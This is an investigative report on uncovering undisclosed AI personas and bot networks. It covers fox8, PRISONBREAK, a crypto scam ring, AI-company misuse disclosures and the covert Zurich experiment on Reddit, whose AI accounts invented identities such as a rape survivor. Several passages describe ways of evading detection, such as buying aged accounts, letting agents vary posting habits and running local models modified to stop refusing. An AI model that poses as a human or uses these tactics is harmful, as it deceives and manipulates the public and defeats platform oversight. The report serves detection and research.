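An investigator without a court order depends on people who are willing to talk, and some brands have tried to stop their video makers from talking. On 21 June 2026 The Guardian reported that companies were publishing supposed customer experiences without telling viewers that the customers were AI-generated, according to PYMNTS's *Brands Employing AI-Created Influencers on Social Media* (2026). OECD's *Brands Use Undisclosed AI-Generated Influencers in Social Media Marketing* adds that the content creators were bound by non-disclosure agreements. The OECD entry is a short AI-generated summary and doesn't include the wording of the agreements or the number of people who signed them.

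Such an agreement is especially effective when the persona is presented as an ordinary customer. Someone who appears once in a thirty-second clip about a face cream has no career to check and perhaps no profile. The person who made the clip may be the only one outside the company who can confirm that AI generated the customer, and they would risk a lawsuit by doing so.

But a non-disclosure agreement is also a signed document connecting a brand with a video maker. A private contract doesn't normally stop a court from ordering someone to give evidence, so in a case like Humann's, the agreement could help prove the connection the brand wanted to hide.

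### Finding the brand and finding the person

No investigation has established how often sellers are identified, because nobody knows how many there are. In the cases with enough detail to compare, investigators usually found out whose product the persona was selling, but less often who had made the persona.

| Persona or videos | Product | Maker of the videos |
|---|---|---|
| Melanskia | Modern Antidote, owned by Silvestrini | Independent creators, not named |
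| Liver video with two AI-made women | Rosabella | Harry Chang |
| Doctor on "poormaninla" | Rosabella | Not identified |
| Buddhist monk in "Tibet" | Fibre supplements and soursop bitters | A "hustler" in Miami, not named |
| Kidney disease ad | Sculptique | Not identified |

The brands were easy to find, since an ad has to show what it sells, but the people were harder to identify. Silvestrini, Washenko and Chang had all talked publicly about their methods, and Washenko and Chang did so to recruit or teach other creators. A seller who stays quiet, registers an anonymous LLC and makes every creator sign a non-disclosure agreement would be much harder to name.

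Personas that sell nothing give investigators even less to follow. *Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media* (Science Feedback, 2026) reports 18 TikTok accounts with AI-made doctors, found in a few hours by searching for "doctor advice" and following the platform's suggestions. Some used deepfakes of real doctors, and most did not openly sell anything. Several had similar names and profile pictures, which might point to a shared operator, but such accounts often copy one another. Science Feedback did not name anyone behind them. TikTok removed the accounts that broke its rule against impersonation.

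These accounts could still make money. TikTok's Creator Rewards Program pays for videos longer than a minute from accounts with at least 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past 30 days, and several of the 18 had many times the required following. If TikTok was paying them, it had payment details for whoever ran them, as OnlyFans presumably did for the account linked to Jessica Foster. But people outside TikTok had no product or shop page they could use to trace the operators.

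## Bot networks: shared patterns and the records of AI companies

Investigators check whether one operator runs several accounts, such as the similar-looking AI doctors on TikTok, by looking for details that unrelated accounts would rarely share.

| What the accounts share | Why it suggests one operator | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Posting hours | A paid team posts during its shifts | People in one time zone keep similar hours |
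| Text or pictures | Someone produced them in a batch | People copy popular posts |
| Accounts that repost them | An operator uses some accounts to promote others | Supporters of a cause repost the same things |
| Registration details | An operator creates accounts in bulk | Many people join a platform after the same event |
| Website code or server | One person built the sites | The sites use the same template or hosting company |
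| Payments | The money reaches one wallet or bank account | The wallet belongs to an exchange with many customers |

DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes an investigation that began with 60 suspected scam websites that shared a Google Analytics tag, a code that sends visitor statistics to the site owner's account. Because someone who copies a web page may copy its tag by accident, the researchers also collected cryptocurrency wallet addresses from the sites that were still online. They found that a group of fake celebrity giveaways shared a wallet, which is stronger evidence of a common operator because a scammer has little reason to send victims' money to a stranger.

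### Two accounts that look human

Suppose that Ruth Tolley, the imaginary ferry captain, and Colin Marsh, supposedly a retired harbour pilot, both campaign on X against a new bridge. Each has an ordinary face and a few hundred followers, and posts once a day. A careful reader would find nothing wrong with either profile, but the two have posted in the same minute five times in 30 days.

If each of them posts at a random moment in a 16-hour day, there are 960 minutes to choose from. Two strangers would then post in the same minute about once every 960 days. There are 142,506 ways to choose five days out of 30, so the chance of at least five matches is about

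**142,506 × (1/960)⁵ ≈ 1 in 6 billion.**

This number overstates the strength of the evidence, because people don't post at random. Tolley and Marsh might both react to the same evening news programme, or use an app that publishes scheduled posts on the hour.

How the investigator found the pair also matters. A search through 100,000 accounts compares about 5 billion pairs, so it would probably turn up a match like this by chance. The same match is much stronger evidence of a shared operator if the investigator already suspected these two accounts for another reason, such as an identical, oddly worded post. Even then, it doesn't show that AI was involved, because one person could be writing both accounts by hand.

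### The fox8 botnet

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, documented an early network that appeared to use ChatGPT. Following an idea from two Twitter users, they searched tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 for the leftover chatbot phrase "as an ai language model". They found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts.

The phrase was poor evidence by itself, because many people were sharing ChatGPT's answers. When the researchers checked 100 of the accounts by hand, they judged that 76 probably belonged to humans. But they noticed that some of the others kept linking to the same three websites. Of the 9,112 accounts, 1,140 had linked to at least one of these sites. The researchers named the network after one of the sites, fox8.news.

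The three sites looked like news outlets but took all their articles from publications such as Forbes and Vox. They listed no editors, and pop-ups urged visitors to install suspicious software. The domain registrations, dated 8 and 9 February 2023, hid the owner's identity, and all three sites used the same server address.

Yang and Menczer thought that even experts would struggle to identify one of the accounts in isolation. Most of the accounts were more than seven years old, and many posted selfies that the operator had stolen from other sites.

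The connections between the accounts were much less natural. Each account had an average of 13.7 followers within the network, and most were close to that average, whereas real follower counts vary widely. Fox8 accounts were also about 12 times as likely to reply to each other as the remaining 7,972 accounts that had posted the phrase. Those accounts were a useful comparison because they also had an interest in AI and some reason to talk to each other.

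Existing detectors did badly. Botometer, which scores individual Twitter accounts using more than 1,000 features, rated nearly all the bots as human. Its developers trained it before ChatGPT's release. The 2023 version of GPTZero gave scores near zero even to tweets in which the chatbot had identified itself as AI.

A text classifier from OpenAI looked more promising. The researchers averaged its scores for each account, and on a set with equal numbers of bots and humans it told them apart fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.84. But it also flagged 815 of 1,986 random accounts. The researchers checked the 250 highest-scoring ones by hand, and only a few looked suspicious. Many of the mistakes came from very short tweets, such as "thank you" and "amen", which got high scores.

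Of the 1,205 tweets in which the bots revealed themselves, 81% were refusals to write harmful content. Yang and Menczer expected this signal to fade as operators filtered out such messages or switched to models that didn't refuse. They also warned that the study might be impossible to repeat, because Twitter had ended free data access for researchers. They did not identify the operator.

### PRISONBREAK

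Later investigators needed other starting points. On 23 June 2025, Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran. At 12:05 local time, while the strikes reportedly continued, the X account @KarNiloufar posted a video that seemed to show an explosion at the prison entrance. Several international news outlets republished it before BBC Persian flagged it as fabricated.

Darren Linvill's team at Clemson University noticed a group of accounts interacting with the video and identified 37 with similar habits. Linvill passed the list to the Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group that investigates digital threats. Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025), in *We Say You Want a Revolution*, expanded it to 53 accounts, all of which urged Iranians to overthrow their government. They called the network PRISONBREAK.

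Almost all the accounts were created in 2023, but 99.5% of their posts came after the start of January 2025. The accounts were busiest between about 10:30 and 18:30 Tehran time. At least 75% of the posts came from X's website, although most people use its phone app. About half of the accounts registered with what looked like the same unusual email provider. X hides most of the address, but the researchers could see the domain's first letter and length, which matched no common service they checked.

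The researchers had high confidence that the 53 accounts were coordinated and did not represent real people. One office worker who dislikes phones might post at these times and in this way, but 53 such people are unlikely to have all opened accounts and then posted almost nothing until the same month.

There is good evidence that AI made some of the videos. In one, a crowd slides along as a single block and a singer's neck tattoo appears and disappears. The profile pictures were mostly ordinary photographs taken from elsewhere, and 30 of the 53 hid the person's face. These were invented people who published AI-made videos, but nobody has shown that AI wrote their posts, so only some of them may count as AI personas in the strict sense.

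An account called @TelAviv_Tehran, which openly used an AI-generated reporter, shared several of the PRISONBREAK network's videos. The researchers were able to examine 83 of the accounts that had reposted one of the reporter's posts. Seventy of them appeared to sell engagement, and all 70 had also reposted PRISONBREAK posts. The researchers concluded with medium confidence that @TelAviv_Tehran and PRISONBREAK were at least partly coordinated. Accounts that sell reposts can have many customers, so the overlap would be weak evidence of coordination without the shared videos.

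It is less certain who ran the network than that it was coordinated. Fittarelli and colleagues said they could not conclusively attribute it to anyone, but they considered an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely with one, the most likely operator. They gave an American agency a medium-high likelihood and any other government a low one.

The researchers' main argument was that the operators seemed to know about the prison strike in advance. One video appeared less than an hour after the first bombs fell, and a professionally edited one followed within an hour of the last bombs. The researchers accepted that a skilled team might have made the videos without knowing about the strike beforehand. The posting hours are weak evidence of where the operators were, because they fit a working day in Israel but also in much of the Middle East and eastern Europe.

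X could probably have added better evidence from its login records. The researchers sent it the list of accounts on 30 September 2025 but had received no answer by the time they published in October, about nine months after the network became active.

### ZachXBT's crypto network

In a post on 23 March 2026, ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator who traces cryptocurrency payments, exposed more than ten X accounts that were spreading panic about war and politics. Live Bitcoin News reproduces the post. The operators bought accounts that already had followers, posted alarming claims several times a day, reposted them from other accounts in the network, and then promoted scams. BeInCrypto's *If Meme Coin Scammers Can Do This* reports that the network used AI personas.

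Buying accounts gets around a check that worked on PRISONBREAK, because a bought account has somebody else's creation date and history. But the operators still had to make money, and on 22 February about ten of the accounts promoted a little-traded token called ORAMAMA at the same time. None of them ever mentioned it again. Blockchain records showed a six-figure dollar profit, according to FinanceFeeds' *Crypto Fraud Ring Exploited War Fears on X*.

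The ten accounts that promoted the token that day also regularly reposted each other, as EtherWorld's *ZachXBT Exposes Fake News Crypto Scam Ring* describes. This makes it less likely that they were unrelated accounts paid by a client. They were exposed 29 days after the promotion, though some may have been running for much longer.

The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Personas Drive Viral Crypto Scams on X* does not name an operator. A public blockchain shows which wallet received the money but not who owns it. An exchange that converted the profits to dollars might know who the owner is.

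### What an AI company can see

An AI company may see an influence operation while its operators are still planning it, whereas outside investigators usually have to wait until an account posts something. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that the company disrupted. Its investigators could see prompts, saved instructions, and account details such as foreign phone numbers. They could not see what happened after an operator copied the text elsewhere, so they relied on public posts and other companies for that.

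OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives an example of a link that outsiders would miss. A user connected with Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, generated seven tweets from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on six X accounts with no declared connection to Rybar. One account had over 600,000 followers, and another had 827.

The six tweets were all different, so a search for copied text would have found nothing. OpenAI could match them because it had the original batch, but it could not establish how the tweets reached the accounts, which also seemed to post material from other sources. Each account may therefore have had a different owner, even though the tweets had the same author.

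Saved instructions can also connect people who seem to work separately. Anthropic found an operation promoting the People's Mojahedin (MEK), an exiled Iranian opposition movement. The operation's members used separate accounts and showed no visible coordination, but they all used the same AI agent platform, with shared rules about banned words, approved sources and avoiding detection. They created avatars that looked like ordinary Iranians and hid that AI had generated them. They also had the agent read roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then chat with his contacts while posing as him.

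Anthropic found that at least four of the people involved worked for official media outlets of the movement's political wing. It thought central direction was likely but could not verify how much control the leadership had.

### Three operations and their operators

Anthropic traced about 70 fake local news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The journalists named in the sites' bylines did not exist. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other X accounts, many with AI-generated profile pictures, commented on the articles. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, mainly for readers in the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

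All the domains were registered within ten weeks in mid-2025. On 11 September that year, the sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anthropic found the operation during a wider investigation of the region and banned the account at some point between December 2025 and August 2026, so the network ran for at least several months. Few real people seem to have engaged with it.

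All the sites used the same hosting set-up, which Anthropic connected to a single operator account. Anthropic names LKM Company without qualification but does not name the clients who paid for the articles. The coverage of Congo suggested a client with an interest in the country's conflict with Rwanda, but Anthropic found no evidence that a government directed the work.

The second operation targeted Malaysian voters with about 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site, Malaysia Pulse. Anthropic's own systems detected the operation. The site's domain dated from 10 May 2026, so the site was less than four months old when Anthropic stopped the operation, though the accounts may have been older.

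Anthropic found "clear links" between the network and BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to it. The network's software made each new account behave normally for a while before using it, and regularly changed the accounts' internet addresses. Customers could choose how many artificial views a target should get, and one request was for a million views on the Malaysian prime minister's account. The operators' dashboard recorded millions of views for another official, but Anthropic could not check those figures and found no evidence that the campaign reached real communities.

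A tip from Meta led OpenAI to the third operation, which it called "No Bell". A single ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, wrote articles and Facebook posts for readers in sub-Saharan Africa. African news sites published many of the articles under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a political scientist with a doctorate from the University of Bergen.

An online report had already concluded that Godsin did not exist. OpenAI searched Norway's national research archive and the university library and also found no trace of him. A picture of "Godsin" matched the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. These checks showed that the expert was almost certainly invented, and OpenAI's records showed that its model had generated articles published under his name.

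OpenAI found 53 articles under Godsin's byline but did not say how long the operation had run or name its operator. The user received feedback in Russian from someone described as a manager, so an organisation was probably behind the account.

### When a platform finds the same network

In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), OpenAI described Chinese-speaking users who posed as Americans and complained that AI data centres were raising electricity bills. They had uploaded work reports to ChatGPT, including one on how to build believable accounts. OpenAI thought they probably worked for a private Chinese technology company, which it did not name, with provincial governments as clients.

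In August 2026, X said it had found about 200,000 accounts in a suspected Chinese bot farm, 200 of which had posted about data centres. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* notes that X's examples included illustrations from OpenAI's report. The overlap supports OpenAI's account, since X has its own records. However, outsiders can't test most of the finding. X did not list the accounts, and TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* adds that X gave no details about the operators, their ties to China or what the other 199,800 accounts were doing.

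OpenAI also has an interest in the subject because it needs data centres. Real people worry about their electricity bills too, and a few hundred fake accounts don't make their complaints false. OpenAI called the debate legitimate and found no evidence that the posts had spread beyond the network.

Independent researchers could help check such findings, but they have lost access to much of the data. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta describes the August announcement as X's first public takedown in years and discusses how political attacks on this research have made foreign influence harder to understand.

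### Models on the operator's own machines

An AI company has useful records only if the operator uses its servers. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so anyone can download a model and run it privately. The developer then receives no prompts and has no account to ban. The operator can also modify the model so it stops refusing requests.

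According to OpenAI's February 2026 report, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

OpenAI used hashtags from the status report to find matching posts on X and other sites. Most of the posts had no engagement. Other documents from the user described 300 operators in one province and experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that the operators ran on their own machines. OpenAI learned about all this only because the user, an official, wanted help with paperwork and didn't use a local model for it.

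A Russian operation left similar records. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a fake think tank in Latin America, which the operators appeared to control through an invented woman called Mia Clark. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to produce campaign content. Such reports can reveal a whole operation, but their writers have good reason to exaggerate its success.

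### Agents that run the accounts

Operators have also begun to let AI decide what their accounts do. Anthropic (2025) described a commercial operation in which Claude chose when bot accounts should comment on, like or share real users' posts. Anthropic could see those decisions because they took place on its service.

The Jerusalem Post's *NYT* recounts a September 2026 New York Times report that groups in China, Iran and Israel had used open-source AI to run thousands of bots. The agents created accounts, posted and coordinated with limited human input, according to *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026). They were therefore not fully autonomous swarms.

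Agents could make networks harder to detect from outside. Fox8's accounts followed one another in a regular pattern, and PRISONBREAK's operators worked office hours. With agents, an operator could give each of thousands of personas its own sleeping hours, friends and writing style without hiring anyone.

Some links would be harder to remove. Accounts that promote a token or attack a politician have to name that token or politician, and scammers need somewhere to receive money. The platform can also compare devices and internet addresses, even when the model runs on the operator's own computer. An operator can disguise these, but doing so takes money and extra equipment, such as Doublespeed's smartphones.

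## Covert experiments: how many personas go unnoticed

Nobody can calculate a detection rate from exposed AI personas alone, because the exposed cases would look the same whether few or many others went unnoticed. Suppose investigators exposed 50 personas in one country last year. That would be 83% of the total if operators there ran 60, but 1% if they ran 5,000.

Comparing separate lists of exposed personas helps only a little in estimating how many go unnoticed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. If reporters had found 40 personas and academics 50, with 10 on both lists, this method would give a total of 40 × 50 ÷ 10 = 200. But the method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a persona more likely to be on the other. Reporters and academics both tend to notice careless and popular personas,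 so their lists overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate is too low.

In a covert experiment, the researchers know how many personas there are because they created them. The result applies only to those personas, on one site and at one time.

### The Zurich experiment

The Reddit forum r/changemyview has almost 4 million members. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it, and they award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, a research team linked to the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on the forum to test how persuasive they were. The team described its method in a draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025):

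1. A language model filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. The team randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post itself. Personalised replies also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their last 100 posts and comments. Community-aligned replies came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.
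3. The system generated 16 candidate replies, and a model judged them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, until one was left.
4. A semi-automated account posted the winner after a random delay of at least 10 minutes, usually around 15.

A researcher checked the comments for harmful content, but the team wrote none of them. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, or about one for every 13.

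The draft reports success rates from 9% for community-aligned replies to 18% for personalised ones, compared with 3% for human commenters. These rates cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts the team answered, because it left out posts that were later deleted. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, also questioned the comparison because the team's instructions allowed the AI to "make up a persona". The experiment may therefore partly show that people who invent their experiences argue better than people who don't.

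The AI used this permission to invent people. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, one account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another claimed to be a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Willison quotes a comment in which the account "markusruscht" described a Hispanic wife and her parents' immigration history.

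Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed a public archive of 1,532 of the comments, from 33 accounts. They found that 43% of the comments claimed an identity in the first person, such as a profession, an ethnicity or an experience. The other 57% gave sceptics no such claim to check. The claims that did appear were nearly impossible to test, because Reddit users normally use made-up usernames and don't have to prove anything about themselves. If Ruth Tolley, the imaginary ferry captain, mentioned thirty years at sea in a debate about ferry fares, other users would probably not check with the ferry company.

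### The 13 accounts that escaped

The team started with 34 accounts. The researchers later told users that Reddit had shadowbanned 21 of them (62%) within the first two weeks, according to Ho's Washington Post report, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. A shadowbanned account can still read the forum, but other users can't see its posts. The other 13 accounts (38%) escaped the shadowban.

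These percentages are rough because they come from only 34 accounts. Even if each account had been an independent test, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 76%. The real uncertainty is larger because one team ran all the accounts in much the same way. A more careful operator might have lost far fewer accounts.

A shadowban doesn't show that Reddit recognised an account as AI. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* attributes the 21 bans to automated spam filters. These filters can react to an account's age, its internet address or how quickly it starts posting. They might catch a person who opened several accounts and immediately began writing long comments, but miss an AI account with a long, ordinary history.

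Reddit's statements do not settle how many of the personas went unnoticed. Ben Lee, its chief legal officer, said the company had not known about the experiment. But a spokesperson told the trade publication Research Live that Reddit had identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed them (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). Lee also said Reddit was "able to detect many of these fake accounts" (Engadget, *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*).

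These statements are compatible, because 21 of 34 is "most", and a filter can block a fake account without anyone learning who runs it or why. A critique in University of Melbourne's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* questioned why Reddit banned the accounts only after the complaint if it had already detected them. Most likely, Reddit had caught the 21 and knew nothing about the other 13.

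Those 13 accounts were still active when the moderators published their names in April 2025. The risk of detection was apparently highest in an account's first two weeks, and accounts that got through them went undetected until the researchers admitted to the experiment.

An operator can also replace the accounts it loses. At Reddit's rate, the team had to open about 2.6 accounts for each one that survived. If each new account has a 62% chance of being caught, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five survives is

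**1 − 0.62⁵ ≈ 91%.**

The filter would still make it more expensive to run thousands of personas, but it offers little protection against someone who needs only one convincing persona.

### Whether anyone suspected

While the experiment was still running, the researchers wrote in their draft that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". They had an interest in this result because it supported their warning that AI botnets could blend into online communities.

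Users also had a reason to keep quiet. *MoMoE* (2025), a paper on AI-assisted moderation, lists "No bad-faith accusation" among the forum's rules. When the moderators revealed the experiment, they said this rule did not apply to comments about the accounts in their post, so they evidently expected it to stop people from discussing fake accounts. A user who thought a supposed trauma counsellor sounded like ChatGPT would normally have risked breaking the rule by saying so in public.

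One claim exists that somebody did. In a discussion on the social network Lemmy, started by a user called FauxLiving, another commenter wrote that a Reddit user had called one of the accounts a bot and that moderators had deleted that user's comment under this rule. The commenter gave no link or name, so this is hearsay.

The moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers. The moderators' public statement, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), doesn't mention any earlier suspicions of their own or reports from users. So there is no confirmed case of anyone on the forum recognising one of the AI accounts, but this is only weak evidence that nobody privately suspected them.

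The accounts were also easy to miss. The 13 surviving accounts together posted about 10 to 15 times a day, the researchers said, while the whole forum averaged 7,000 posts a day, so they wrote roughly one in every 470 to 700 posts. A regular reader might occasionally have seen one of their comments, but had little chance of noticing a pattern across the accounts, as the investigators of fox8 and PRISONBREAK did. The Melbourne critique points out that Reddit hosts so much AI-generated content that the researchers may have been testing whether one language model could persuade another.

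### The moderators, Reddit and the university

The team contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after collecting its data, and gave them a list of accounts. The moderators filed an ethics complaint with the university and waited for its answer before telling users on 26 April. They wrote that they would have refused permission if asked, and that the forum was "a decidedly human space".

Two days later, Lee called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned all the accounts and said it was preparing formal legal demands against the university and the researchers, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports.

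The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024 and called it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but the advice was not binding. The moderators said the team later switched from the arguments the committee had reviewed to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

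After the complaint, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. But within days of the moderators' post, the researchers apologised and decided not to publish. The university promised stricter reviews that would involve the communities concerned.

The university then distanced itself from the work, telling Swissinfo that the researchers were responsible because the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the Reddit study only afterwards. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* adds that Zurich's data protection commissioner had not opened a formal investigation at that point, partly because it was unclear whether to investigate the university or individuals. The university and the moderators both withheld the researchers'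 names, so they remained publicly anonymous even after a full confession, much like the operators of Sienna Rose and Jessica Foster.

Outside researchers objected most strongly to the lack of consent. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I’ve ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. The moderators noted that OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the forum to study persuasion without deceiving anyone.

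Researchers can use a downloaded copy to test whether an argument is persuasive, but not whether anyone notices a hidden account. Testing that requires users to be unaware of the experiment, but the moderators can know about it. A team could therefore have asked the moderators first and still measured what users noticed, although it would have learned nothing about how vigilant the moderators were. These moderators would have refused, and other communities may well refuse too, which is one reason there are so few experiments like this.

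### Bots on eight platforms

A team led from the University of Notre Dame avoided the ethical problem by having its bots say very little. In *Social Media Bot Policies*, Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues (2024) opened accounts by hand on eight platforms, then used a program to log in and post through an ordinary web browser. GPT-4o generated the text and DALL·E 3 the images. The researchers looked for removals, flags and labels from 10 June to 31 July 2024.

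| Platform | Relevant rule at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| X | No automation outside its official interface | No action |
| Reddit | Mostly left to each forum | No action in the team's own private forum |
| Mastodon | Bots must identify themselves and users must disclose generative AI | No action |
| Facebook | No accounts run by scripts | Three suspensions, then a successful post |
| Instagram | No accounts run by scripts | Three suspensions, then a successful post |
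| Threads | No accounts run by scripts | Access lost with the Instagram accounts, then a successful post after a phone check |
| TikTok | Realistic AI content needs a label | Repeated CAPTCHA tests, but no action against an unlabelled video |
| LinkedIn | No bots | No action |

Radivojevic and colleagues concluded that all eight platforms had failed to detect and prevent the bots. That is harsh on Facebook and Instagram, which each stopped three attempts out of four, a higher rate than Reddit managed against the Zurich accounts. It is also harsh on Reddit, where the bot broke no rule that the platform could have enforced. But the count makes sense from the perspective of an operator, who can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

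Like the shadowbans, the suspensions probably had little to do with AI. The researchers suspected that Meta's systems had reacted to frequent logins during testing, and perhaps to the lack of profile pictures and personal details. An operator who logged in less often and filled in the profile might have avoided suspension.

The posts also gave the platforms very little to detect. Most contained only the word "test", which reads the same whether a person or GPT-4o writes it. The bots did not reply to anyone, follow anyone or invent a life story. The study therefore tested whether platforms notice automated posting, and it can't show whether they would have recognised an AI persona that argued with people for months. Detection systems may also have changed a good deal since 2024.

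*Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) used a YouTube account that, unlike a covert persona, was labelled as AI. The account, SU Sleuth, was described in its profile as an AI agent that checked facts and tried to start constructive debates. It commented on videos about diet culture and the "manosphere", a group of online communities focused on masculinity. Some people liked its comments or argued with it at length. One replied "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis and then stopped responding.

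The researchers thought the admission in the profile had highly likely put some users off. If they are right, an operator who wants to persuade people has a reason to leave it out. But the experiment had no account without the admission for comparison, and viewers who never opened the profile may not have seen it.

### How well people recognise AI when they are looking for it

Most recognition tests warn participants that some of what they see comes from AI. The warning makes the tests easier to run ethically, but it also makes participants much more suspicious than someone scrolling through a forum.

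An earlier Notre Dame experiment came fairly close to real use. The researchers set up a private server on the social network Mastodon, where people and AI bots discussed politics in three rounds of four days each. After every round, the people said which accounts they thought were bots, and 58% of their judgements were wrong (Wampler, 2024). They knew that bots were present and had days to study them. Because they judged whole accounts, the result is more relevant to personas than a test on single messages. However, the models are now old, since the team presented the study in March 2024 (University of Notre Dame, *AI Among Us*).

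In a March 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, a result mentioned in Vice's *AI chatbots secretly ran a mind control experiment on Reddit*. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a model, then had to choose which was the person. Judges who couldn't tell the difference would have picked the model half the time, so they usually found GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to play a human character, more convincing than the real person. The 73% figure doesn't measure how many AI accounts would go unnoticed on a social network, where nobody has to choose between two candidates and a conversation can last for months.

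People often look for the wrong signs. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants judging whether a group discussion was AI-written pointed to a lack of sarcasm and swearing, too much politeness, long explanations, and excessive agreement with other users. An operator can change most of these with an instruction or a different model. Excessive agreement would not have exposed the Zurich accounts. Jaidka and Ahmed found disagreement or correction in 93% of the accounts' comments, and the accounts were more adversarial than the human commenters.

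Two widely quoted figures may make people seem worse at spotting AI music and video than they are. In a survey by Deezer and the polling company Ipsos, 97% of people could not tell AI music from human music. In a test by the consumer group Which?, 70% failed to sort all the videos correctly into real and AI-made. Both figures are shares of people who failed, so they depend heavily on what counts as a pass.

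If listeners must label all three songs correctly to pass a test, seven out of eight people who flip a coin will fail. Someone who is right about 90% of individual videos has only a 35% chance of labelling ten without a mistake (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), so about 65% of such people would fail a ten-video test even though they are quite good at recognising AI. The r/RealOrAI forum's score of 72.3% is easier to interpret because it counts correct verdicts on single items.

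Practice can greatly improve detection, at least for text. In 2025 Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer hired people to read 300 articles and decide whether a human or an AI had written each one. Among five readers who often used language models for their own writing, the majority verdict was wrong about only one article, even though some of the AI texts had been paraphrased or rewritten to sound more human. These readers noticed typical AI vocabulary, but also judged qualities such as originality and clarity.

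Some of r/changemyview's 3.8 million members presumably have the same skill. But the five readers were paid to judge every article, and they read full articles, while the typical Zurich comment was 226 words long. If five practised readers each spent a minute on every one of the forum's 7,000 daily posts, they would need more than 580 hours a day in total.

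## How long exposure took

The public learned of the Zurich accounts about five months after the first one began posting, and only because the researchers admitted running them. Other personas lasted from three weeks to more than two years before somebody published evidence against them. Seven of the cases have usable dates for both the start and the exposure.

| Persona or network | First appearance | First published evidence | Confirmation | Action taken | Audience at exposure | Decisive signal | Investigator | Operator named |
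|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Velvet Sundown | 5 June 2025 | By 28 June 2025 | Band's statement, 5 July | Deezer label, 20–28 June | Over 400,000 monthly listeners | Untraceable musicians, plus Deezer's label | Reddit users, Dalla Riva, music press | No |
| Sienna Rose | 28 September 2025 (uncertain) | 14 January 2026 | None | Deezer label, date unknown | About 3 million monthly listeners | Deezer's audio detector | Listeners, music press, BBC | No |
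| Jessica Foster | 27 November 2025 | 5–11 March 2026 | Army found no record, 20 March | Instagram removal, 18–22 March | About 1 million followers | Errors in the uniform | Veterans, forum users, Spanish press, Fast Company | No |
| Margaux Blanchard | April 2025 (day unknown) | 21 August 2025 | None from the operator | Wired withdrew its article in May, others in August | Unknown | A town and sources nobody could find | Jacob Furedi, Press Gazette | No |
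| Zurich accounts | November 2024 (day unknown) | 26 April 2025 | Researchers' own disclosure | Reddit hid 21 of 34 early, then banned all | Forum of almost 4 million members | Confession | None | University only |
| PRISONBREAK | January 2025 (approximate) | October 2025 | None | None reported | Unknown | Shared account patterns | Clemson University, Citizen Lab | Suspected only |
| San Francisco Download | 2023 (day unknown) | May 2026 | Drew Chapin admitted running a sister site | Unknown | Part of 44,000 visitors to 17 sites | Shared website code | Florida Trib, Question Everything | Yes |

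Melanskia, the fox8 bots and the revived *Ashland Daily Tidings* are not in the table because their first appearances are too hard to date.

### Conflicting dates

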